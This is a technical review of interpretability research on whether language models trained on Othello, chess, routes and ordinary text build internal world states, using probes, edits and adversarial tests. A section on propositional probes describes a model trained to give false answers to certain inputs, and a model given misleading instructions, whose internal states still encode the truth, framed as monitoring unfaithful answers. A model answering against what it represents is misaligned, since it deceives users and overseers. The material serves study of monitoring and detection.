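Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Occasional mistakes cannot explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

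The faults mattered once a ride left its planned route. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes went from 99% valid routes to 69%. When they replaced 10% of turns, only 8% of its routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half its turns were random.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did much better. It treated different histories of the same position alike in 98% of cases and found all the differences between positions. The version trained on championship games treated such histories alike in 0% of cases and found 27% of the differences. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own, 97% of the random-games model's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

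Li and colleagues had already reported more illegal moves and less accurate probes for the championship model, so Vafa and colleagues are only partly right that the older tests had rated these two models similarly. Karvonen also reports that the editing techniques that worked on the model trained on random games gave poor results on one trained on human games. The different methods therefore give fairly consistent results for Othello, and the taxi results should not count against the model on which most of the successful edits were made.

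General-purpose language models of the time were also inconsistent on these tests. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated but treated equivalent sets of clues alike in only 21% of cases.

### A board computed from many local rules

Othello-GPT's good results do not show that it updates the board after every move, as a short program would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot feed a finished board back into its earlier layers. Updating the board move by move would therefore take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight.

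Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the model in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in an early layer fires when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the board representation towards B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. This is correct if the new disc has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. The neuron sometimes fires when that has not happened, and the model then reaches the right board only in later layers. The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

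Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the end. The researchers counted 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of them with an F1 above 0.99. Switching off one of these neurons usually lowered the probability of the matching move slightly and barely affected other moves. In the final layer, switching off a neuron raised the matching move's probability instead, which suggests that neurons there reduce the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a compact general algorithm.

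This account is compatible with the idea that the model uses a board, though people sometimes present it as an alternative. Some of the local rules build the board representation, and other neurons respond to patterns in it. A large enough collection of rules can also perform almost perfectly, as Othello-GPT's test results show. Soundness is less likely under this account, because there may be rare positions that no rule covers.

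Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT can identify the legal moves before it has computed the full board. This starts around move 30 and becomes more common as the game goes on. Simple shortcuts may be enough by then, because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. But the model still uses the board at that stage. Edits to its board representation in 1,000 late-game positions left an average of only 0.112 errors, about the same as for positions in general. The board and the shortcuts probably both contribute to the prediction.

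### What the model learns from a new task

All these experiments examine a model on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model learns from a new task. A model's inductive bias is the kind of solution it tends towards when it has only a few examples to learn from. If training has organised a model around board positions, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, even on a new task. The paper calls its method an "inductive bias probe", although the method doesn't apply a classifier to the model's activations.

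For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the transformer further on 100 labelled lists of moves, and recorded the labels it predicted for new lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label, while an untrained network scored 0.71. The transformer scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network.

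The model was most likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This makes sense because the original training rewarded only information that helps predict legal moves.

The board may still be useful for new tasks. After further training, the transformer predicted whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network without the original training. Random labels may be an unusually hard test, since one board's label doesn't help predict another's.

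In the paper's best-known example, the researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

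They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The answers of a simple method given the true masses and distances led to Newton's law every time.

That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could not work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from every test system in the training data. In a separate test on the planets in our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. The transformer had evidently learned to continue orbits without learning a law of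 force that it could apply elsewhere. But this is weak evidence about how Othello-GPT chooses its moves, because the transformer was not originally trained to predict forces, whereas the board in Othello determines every legal move.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity tested soundness directly by pitting chess models against opponents designed to make the models break the rules. The opponent plays white and makes only legal moves. It wins if the model, playing black, makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

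The researchers trained 24 models with 12 layers and 86 million parameters each. Three of the six datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million or 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. For each dataset, one model learned the usual task of predicting the next move, and another learned to spread its probability over all legal moves. The researchers also trained a second version of each model with a linear board probe on its last layer. They trained this "joint probe" together with the model, so that the model adapted to make the board readable.

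The most effective opponent looks one move ahead and plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Another opponent plays the move that makes the board probe least accurate. The "least likely move" opponent, taken from 2024 work by Vafa and colleagues, plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability. For comparison, one opponent plays at random and another plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability.

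Each model played 1,000 games against each opponent, starting from different openings in its training data. The table gives the percentage of games in which the models trained on 10 million random games broke the rules.

| Opponent's choice of move | Next move | Next move, joint probe | All legal moves | All legal moves, joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites an illegal reply | 97.2 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
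| Misleads the board probe | 54.1 | 52.8 | 81.1 | 75.7 |
| Least likely move | 51.6 | 39.4 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| Random | 67.3 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 83.9 |
| Model's preferred move | 17.2 | 19.2 | 90.0 | 84.5 |

The model in the first column made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary games it had not seen, yet it broke the rules in 97.2% of games against the strongest opponent. None of the 24 models was sound. Balogh and Jelasity found the same pattern in 24 more models with the LLaMA architecture, and also when the models sampled their moves instead of always playing the most likely one.

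The 97.2% covers different kinds of error. In 44.5% of games the model made an illegal move, and in 50.2% it declared the game over too early or failed to end it when it was over. A wrong ending breaks the rules and refutes soundness, but it is weaker evidence that the model lost track of the pieces, so the 97.2% does not show that this happened in nearly every game.

The higher rates for models trained on all legal moves are also misleading, because these models usually lasted longer. Against the strongest opponent, their games averaged 81 moves, compared with 52 for the next-move model. Many of them failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. They had apparently learned something about game length that is not part of the rules of chess.

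The next-move model trained on Lichess games seemed much more reliable in familiar positions, breaking the rules in fewer than 40% of games against the strongest opponent. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. Good human moves had probably kept the earlier games close to the training data, where the model rarely had to rely on general rules.

### Testing whether the chess models use the board

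Balogh and Jelasity conclude from several kinds of evidence that the decoded board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their models.

If a model relied on the board that the probe decodes, an opponent whose moves make that decoded board wrong should cause many illegal moves. Such an opponent did make the probe much less accurate, but it often caused no more illegal moves than an opponent playing at random. Training the models jointly with a probe raised the probe's accuracy to almost 100% in those trained on large datasets, but the models broke the rules about as often as before.

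The researchers also computed two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's error and one for the error in the next-move prediction. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase an error fastest. The two gradients were almost exactly at right angles in all 24 models, so a small change along the probe's gradient would make the decoded board worse but barely affect the predicted move.

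The models made some illegal moves against an opponent that misled the probe. In the next-move model trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of these moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, or 5% with a joint probe. The decoded board was therefore usually good enough to rule out the move, but the model played it anyway. The evidence against a link between the decoded board and the model's moves was weaker for the models trained on 500,000 games, where 26% to 58% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

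The internal information here is more accurate than the output. This is striking, but less surprising for the models with a joint probe, because their training explicitly rewarded them for making the board readable.

### Why the edits worked in other models

The results seem to contradict the successful edits, but the probes differed in placement. Balogh and Jelasity put theirs on the last layer, after which the model only converts the activation into probabilities with a weighted sum. Working out legal moves from a board takes more than a weighted sum, because a rook's move, for example, depends on whether every square along its path is empty. So even a model that relies heavily on the board would have to use it in earlier layers.

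This fits the earlier experiments, in which edits near the end of the network had little or no effect in two eight-layer models, Hazineh and colleagues' Othello model and Karvonen's chess model. In the chess model, 42.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after the last-layer edit, compared with 41.0% without any edit. The gradient test would probably have found no causal role in these models either, although they clearly used the board at other depths.

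The probes' labels may also have contributed. Balogh and Jelasity's probes classified pieces as white or black, while those of Karvonen and of Nanda and colleagues distinguished the player's own pieces from the opponent's. Without joint training, the probe for the model trained on 10 million random games identified only 88% of the pieces correctly, so it may not have found the directions the model uses.

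Depth and labels do not explain why a model plays an illegal move when a correct board is available, but the kinds of error suggest that its rules may be incomplete. Many of the illegal moves involved pieces that could not move, jumps over other pieces or a king stepping next to the enemy king. A model with incomplete rules, like the imaginary model with the faulty rule for column 7, can make such mistakes even with a correct board. In that case, the illegal moves refute soundness but do not show that the model does not use the board. The edits show that a model uses the board in typical positions, but it may not do so in positions chosen to make it fail.

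Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, so their conclusion still lacks its most direct test. Researchers could train probes at every layer of the 24 models, labelling pieces as the player's own or the opponent's. They could then remove a piece from the decoded board at each layer and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. If the edits worked in the middle layers but failed in the last, depth would explain most of the disagreement. If they failed at every layer despite accurate probes, these models would differ from Karvonen's in how they choose moves. Running the gradient test on the last layer of Karvonen's models would take less work and could be done first. If the gradients were at right angles there too, the test could not be used to distinguish a model that uses its board from one that does not.

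A second experiment could find the cause of individual illegal moves. Many chess positions can be reached through different sequences of moves, and a model may reply legally after one sequence and illegally after another. Researchers could copy the board component of a middle-layer activation from the run with the legal reply into the run with the illegal one. If the illegal move disappeared, the cause would be how the model had represented the board. If it remained, the model had probably misapplied the rules or chosen the move without using the board.

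## World states in models trained on ordinary text

Othello-GPT and the chess models learned only from game records. Most language models learn from books, news and websites, and researchers use the phrase "world model" for two things inside them. One is a store of facts about the real world, such as where Marseille is or when Dante died. The other is the state of a situation that the prompt describes, such as what a chest contains after someone takes a key out of it. A board position is the second kind, because it changes as the text goes on.

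Probes for facts about the world and probes for the state of a story need different controls. A probe that recovers Marseille's latitude must draw on something the model learned in training, but training text contains crude geographic information because the names of neighbouring places tend to appear with the same words. A useful baseline is therefore a much simpler system trained on similar text. The prompt determines what a chest in a story contains, and a probe for its contents may succeed because the prompt states the answer outright or because chests in such stories are usually empty. The baselines here are guesses that ignore the events, such as guessing that nothing has changed since the start.

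### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from the Llama-2 models. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates, ran each name through the model, and stored the residual stream at the name's last token. Because latitude and year are continuous, they used ridge regression instead of a classifier. It chooses the weights W that minimise

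‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where each row of A is the activation for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or years, and λ penalises large weights. They measured the fit on held-out names with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
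| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Death years of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes' fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. MLP probes did little better than linear ones and sometimes did worse. Adding a question about the location to the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the fit.

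Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no map. If the model only stored which country each place is in, a probe could learn to output 47 degrees north for everything in France, which is close enough for both Paris (49) and Marseille (43). The geometry would then be in the probe's weights rather than in the model. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places' predictions that fell closer to the true location, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, and add that a hierarchy of regions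 could produce the same result.

They also found individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions and whose activity followed location or date. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its value in prompts that ended with "was written in 19", the model predicted a different decade for the song, the film and the book they show. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than any R², but it covers one neuron and a few titles, and the fixed value may lie outside the neuron's normal range.

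### How much geography word statistics contain

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much such statistics could explain on the same data. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which summarise the words that each word tends to appear with. A static vector is the same in every context, and no network processes the name. When a name had several words, he averaged their vectors.

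Averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. Barenholtz also tried static vectors trained on Wikipedia that each represent a particular person or place instead of a word, so each town called Washington has its own. The table compares the two kinds of vector on the names that have one of these Wikipedia vectors.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error for places |
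|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for each entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

The words that indicate where a place is are often unrelated to location. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to words such as "ucla" and "anaheim".

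R² is also a poor measure of whether a model contains a map. A predictor that is given only each place's country, and outputs that country's average position, gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only about 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe.

One of Barenholtz's tests is more favourable to the models than these figures. He removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the country, which left an R² of almost zero, and trained a new probe on the rest. For Llama-2-7B, this probe's correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The activations therefore contain more information about positions within a country than the original probe used. When he also removed the static vectors' contribution, the correlations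 fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so such simple word statistics do not account for most of the ordering.

The comparison with entity vectors is also slightly unfair to the language models, because each entity vector is already labelled with the right person or place, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, the source of most of the names. Barenholtz accepts this and does not conclude that the models lack a map. But when he held out whole continents, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average position.

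A transformer's embedding table, which assigns each token a vector before the first layer, is itself a set of static word vectors. In both of Barenholtz's language models, this table predicted coordinates about as well as GloVe. The result was similar in a small 2026 experiment with transformers trained on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. Replacing an activation with one from another route made the model continue as if it were at the other location, with an effect of 0.94, and the embedding table alone accounted for about 0.74 of it. In an Othello model from the same experiment, the board signal built up over several layers. This difference makes sense because a street corner is in the same place in every text, while the owner of a disc depends on the moves so far.

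*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect models to learn maps from word statistics. It proves that, in word embeddings, simple correlations between words are enough to arrange months in a circle, historical dates along a curve and places on a curved sheet. It finds the same shapes in larger language models.

The objection therefore shows that a high R² is not enough to establish a coherent map. It does not show that the model has no map, because any model trained on text has to learn geography from word statistics. It is still unknown whether the model uses what it learned as a map, for instance to judge which of two towns is closer to a third, and a regression on activations cannot settle that.

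### Beakers and text adventures

Whether a particular chest is empty depends on what has happened to it in the text, so a static vector cannot encode it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed BART and T5 for this kind of information. These are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the whole input and a decoder then writes the continuation. Unlike in the models discussed so far, the encoder's activation for a word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

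The researchers used two kinds of text. In Alchemy, each text describes several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. In TextWorld, a player of a text adventure walks around rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue such texts, froze the models, and then probed for whether statements about the final state, such as "the chest is empty", were true. In TextWorld, the truth of a statement can also be unknown, for example if the player has not looked inside the chest.

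To test a statement about an object, the researchers ran the statement through the language model as a sentence and averaged the resulting activations into one vector. They made a second vector by averaging the activations for the words that mention the object in the text. A linear classifier then used the two vectors to predict whether the statement was true. The researchers counted an object as correct only if the probe got every statement about it right.

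| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, objects correct | Alchemy, whole states correct | TextWorld, objects correct | TextWorld, whole states correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most frequent state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

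The Alchemy result looks modest next to the baselines. Guessing that every beaker still holds what it held at the start is right for 63% of beakers, only 13 points below the best probe. The probe's advantage is clearer for whole states, because that guess never gets all the beakers right, but even the T5 probe does so in only one text out of seven.

In Alchemy, the probe worked best on the words of the relevant beaker's initial description, especially its colour, and hardly beat the most-frequent-state guess on another beaker's description. Since the initial description never changes, its activations must include information from the instructions that follow. In TextWorld, by contrast, using the mentions of a different object lowered the probe's score by only one to three points.

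To test whether the models use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of Alchemy texts with the same starting state. One text ends by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They ran the encoder on both texts, then took the first text's activations and replaced those for the second beaker's description with the ones from the second text. If the activations carry the beakers' contents, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions to pour from either. The share of continuations that were possible with both beakers empty rose from 38% to 75% for T5 and from 20% to 58% for BART.

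This interchange intervention is the strongest part of the study, because the words of the replaced description are identical in both runs and only their activations differ. It does not show how the model represents the state. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) agreed with a modest interpretation, in which the model attaches to each object the most recent text about it and what that text implies. The intervention also does not show whether a model's mistakes come from a wrong internal state or from misusing a correct one, a limit acknowledged in the 2021 paper.

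The world states that models learned from ordinary text were evidently incomplete. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gave a model the true state of the beakers during training on Alchemy, and this improved its predictions of both the state and the text. It would have helped little if ordinary training had already produced an accurate state.

### Keeping only what the goal requires

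Other researchers looked for the states of objects in a similar but harder task and got negative results. Li, Cao and Cheung argue in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (NeurIPS 2024) that the studies disagree because they ignore what the model needs the state for. A model that only has to report how many objects are in each box can discard which objects they are. A probe for the location of a particular object, such as a key, would then fail even though the model had tracked everything the task required.

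The paper makes this precise with state abstraction, an idea from reinforcement learning. An abstraction φ groups states whose differences do not matter for some purpose. The most detailed abstraction in the study keeps enough information to predict how every action will change the world. A coarser one keeps only the long-term value Q* of each action, so φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a. The coarsest keeps only the best next action.

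In the study's planning task, RePlace, the model has to move objects between containers until the arrangement matches a described goal. In one example, the agent stands at a basket that contains a creature and a letter, and only the creature should stay there. Four other containers hold a car, a key, a beer, a coat and a crown.

| What the abstraction preserves | What the model must keep in this example |
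|---|---|
| The effects of every action on the world | The current and intended place of every object, and the agent's position |
| The value of every action for the goal | The agent's position, what it holds, what is nearby, and which containers it still has to visit |
| The best next action | Take the letter from the nearby basket |

Fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which Llama2-13B reached the goal from 3% to 88%, and Mistral-7B from 2% to 92%. Two-layer neural probes were trained on the last hidden state before the model wrote its next action. In the models that could do the task, the probes recovered the information relevant to the goal better than the full state of the world. In models that performed almost at random, they recovered neither well.

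This could explain why the Othello probes succeeded. The legal moves in Othello depend on most of the board, so a model that keeps only what it needs to predict them must still keep most of the board. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which fits this explanation. The explanation also implies that decoding the board from an Othello model is weak evidence that language models keep a full record of situations whose details don't matter for the next word.

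The results may also conflict because the studies probed different activations. Li, Cao and Cheung concentrated on the state from which the model chooses its next action, whereas the 2021 study averaged activations over the words that mention each object. A model may store the key's location at the word "key" and retrieve it only when a question requires it. The location could then be missing from the last hidden state because the model had not retrieved it, even though the model had not discarded it.

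### Decoding who lives where

The probes for beakers and containers test statements that a researcher wrote in advance. With 50 names and 50 countries, there are 2,500 statements of the form "X lives in Y", and the number grows quickly as more properties are added. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) avoids listing every statement by decoding the parts of a statement separately and then combining them. Its example is the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."

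The difficulty is that finding the four words is not enough, because the same words could also describe Alice in Peru and Bob in Laos. The model has to record which name belongs with which country, which researchers call binding. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activation for a name or a country is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the word's meaning and one for the pair it belongs to:

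Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b(pair 1), and Z(Laos) = g(Laos) + c(pair 1).

The probe works in three steps:

1. **Find the values.** A name probe and a country probe go through the text token by token. Each has one direction per possible value and picks the value whose direction gives the largest weighted sum, or "none" if all the sums are below a threshold. The name probe returns Alice and Bob, and the country probe returns Laos and Peru.
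2. **Find the bindings.** The method projects the activations onto the binding subspace, a small set of directions that carries the information about pairs, and computes a similarity between each country and each name.
3. **Compose the propositions.** Each country goes to the name with the highest similarity. Since a country can only be a place of residence in this setting, the results are LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

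The second step might look like this, with invented numbers and a subspace of only two dimensions. Each similarity is the sum of the products of the matching entries.

| | Alice (2, 0) | Bob (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Laos (1.8, 0.4) | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Peru (0.2, 1.6) | 0.4 | 3.2 |

In this subspace, Laos is most similar to Alice and Peru to Bob. Swapping the vectors for the two names there would match Alice with Peru and Bob with Laos without changing the words.

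To find the subspace in a real model, Feng and colleagues first erase the bindings by moving the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries. This lowers the probability of the right answer to about 0.5, which is chance level. They then consider moving the names apart along a direction x and the countries apart along a direction y. If x and y correspond to each other, the binding returns and the probability F(x, y) of the right answer rises. The matrix of second derivatives of F shows which pairs of directions have this effect, and the method keeps the 50 strongest of 5,120 dimensions.

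In texts about three people, swapping two names' components in this subspace made the model give each person the other's country when it answered questions. The same swap failed for the second and third person in a subspace that distributed alignment search had found using texts about two people.

### Correct propositions and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues tested the method on Tulu-2-13B, an assistant model based on Llama 2. Every text gave the country, job and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. They trained the probes only on simple sentences, then tested them on simple sentences, short stories and Spanish translations. Their main measure was the Jaccard index, the number of propositions in both the decoded and the true set divided by the number in either. If five of six decoded propositions are correct, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

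| Texts | Probe, Jaccard index | Model's answers, Jaccard index | Probe, all six correct | Model's answers, all six correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |

Under normal conditions, then, asking the model works at least as well as using the probe. Most of the probe's difficulty with Spanish seems to come from vocabulary, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the texts. With a random subspace in place of the binding subspace, the index for simple sentences fell to 0.33. Assigning each property to one of the two people by coin toss would give the same score, since three of the six predicted propositions would be correct, out of nine distinct propositions in the predicted and true sets combined.

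When something made the model answer wrongly, the probe was affected less than the model's answers. When a misleading instruction accompanied the text, the index for the model's answers dropped to about 0.5 on all three kinds of text, while the probe's stayed between 0.76 and 0.99. After further training taught the model to give false answers to certain inputs, its answers scored 0.00 and the probe 0.68, compared with 0.78 for both before that training. When the text contradicted stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, both the probe and the answers were less accurate than when it agreed with them, but the probe's accuracy fell much less.

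Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can represent its input correctly and still answer unfaithfully. The first two cases support this, but both favour that result. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly needs some access to the right answer to avoid it, and training only on false answers puts little pressure on the model to change how it processes the text. The stereotype case is less artificial, but part of the error was already in the bindings, so a probe that reads them would repeat that part.

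Anyone reading the text could also get the correct propositions from it, so a second, unaffected language model could have caught the same false answers. But the probe also helps locate the error. If the decoded proposition is right and the answer is wrong, the error probably arose after the model read the passage.

Even without interference, a model may fail to use a state it has represented. Lepori and colleagues argued in 2026 that the representations a model builds from its prompt may not be accessible when it makes later predictions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples in the prompt can lead the model to use these representations.

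The method's range is still narrow. With three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swaps between them had worked. The binding subspace also partly reflects the order in which names and properties appear. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a related subspace and proposes using it for the same kind of monitoring. Its position changes from text to text, but its structure stays stable when the text is shuffled. Models also use binding when they track what characters believe.

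*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more basic limitation of probes. They need training examples with known answers, so they can only find the kinds of proposition that someone thought to look for. Building propositions from parts lets a probe find many more of them, but a probe for names, countries, jobs and foods cannot detect the proposition that Alice is planning to move.

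### Spatial layouts and dialogue

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. The probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from Llama-3.2-3B. This is very weak evidence of a spatial model, because the word "above" is in the sentence and a text-only baseline could detect it.

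Their tests of geometry are more informative. If the model represents space, the direction for "above and left" should be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". At layer 24, the angle between the diagonal direction and the sum averaged 67 degrees for the four flat diagonals. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 67 degrees still indicates some common structure. The angle averaged 6 degrees after the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. But those dimensions contain only part of each vector, and most of what the model represents about "above and left" seems to lie outside them.

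Opposite relations show a similar gap. "In front" and "behind" should point in exactly opposite directions, but at layer 24 they were off by 84 degrees in the full space and 6 degrees in the reduced one. Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model with these directions and report that the model uses them. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the intended relation word. Steering could meet that criterion by making the model more likely to write "above", without changing where it represents the cup.

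A better test of whether a model tracks a described state is to change one detail and check whether its answers change with it. *PRAGWORLD*, a 2026 benchmark by Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, does this with conversations between two people. For example, one speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the reply is changed from "he didn't" to "he did". The seven types of alteration also include swapping two objects, changing a number and replacing "all" with "some". The researchers altered 500 conversations by hand and generated 2,114 more with GPT-4's help. Each conversation is followed by a yes-or-no question. Under the benchmark's robust accuracy measure, a model is correct only if it answers correctly for the original conversation and all its altered versions.

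| Model (hand-altered set) | Originals correct | Altered versions correct | Robust accuracy | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when it is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79% | 74% | 49% | 66% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 72% | 49% | 55% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 71% | 43% | 53% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 99% |

None of the ten models reached 50%, though the best, GPT-3.5, reached 67% on the generated set. All ten date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Robust accuracy is also strict. A model with an independent 75% chance of answering each of five versions correctly would get all five right in only 24% of cases.

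Llama-3.2-3B, whose spatial probes are nearly perfect, does particularly badly here. Much of its failure comes from answering "no" to almost everything, which may be due more to a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no" than to a wrong internal state.

Vashistha and colleagues switched off the MLP in one layer of the models at a time. They call a layer useful if accuracy then falls and harmful if it rises, and they link the harmful layers to shortcuts and irrelevant cues. However, small rises will occur by chance when a model has dozens of layers, and a rise does not show what the layer was doing. They did not train probes for the objects' locations, so it is unclear whether a model that gives the wrong answer about the oranges fails to represent the changed reply or represents it and answers "no" anyway.

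## Decoding what a character believes

A board or a beaker has one correct state at any moment, but a story about people can involve several versions of the same state, because a character may be wrong about where things are. To predict what the character will do, a reader has to keep track of both the character's version and the real one.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, in which a character's belief differs from what is true in the story. BigToM, a dataset that GPT-4 wrote by filling in templates, contains many such stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a cappuccino, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the false-belief version, Noor does not see the swap, so she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.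 In the true-belief version, she sees it and knows the pitcher now contains almond milk.

A model that always answers with the real contents of the pitcher gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. Researchers therefore also report a joint score, the share of stories for which the model answers both versions correctly.

### Why test scores are disputed

In one study of false-belief tasks, GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. But Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make language models fail. In one task, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and models correctly predict that a person who reads the label will expect chocolate. When the bag is made of transparent plastic, models that passed the original task still predict that the person will expect chocolate, even though the person can see the popcorn.

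In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that neither result is easy to interpret. A model can pass for the wrong reason. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually there. A model can also fail for the wrong reason, such as not connecting transparency with seeing. People also make more mistakes on the altered tasks, though fewer than the models in that comparison.

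Hu and colleagues think the dispute over whether language models have a theory of mind persists partly because researchers mean different things by "having" one. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. The two can differ, as when a lookup table gives the right product of two numbers without multiplying them. Researchers use probes to study the computation, but a decoded belief is at most a result of that computation and does not show how the model reached it.

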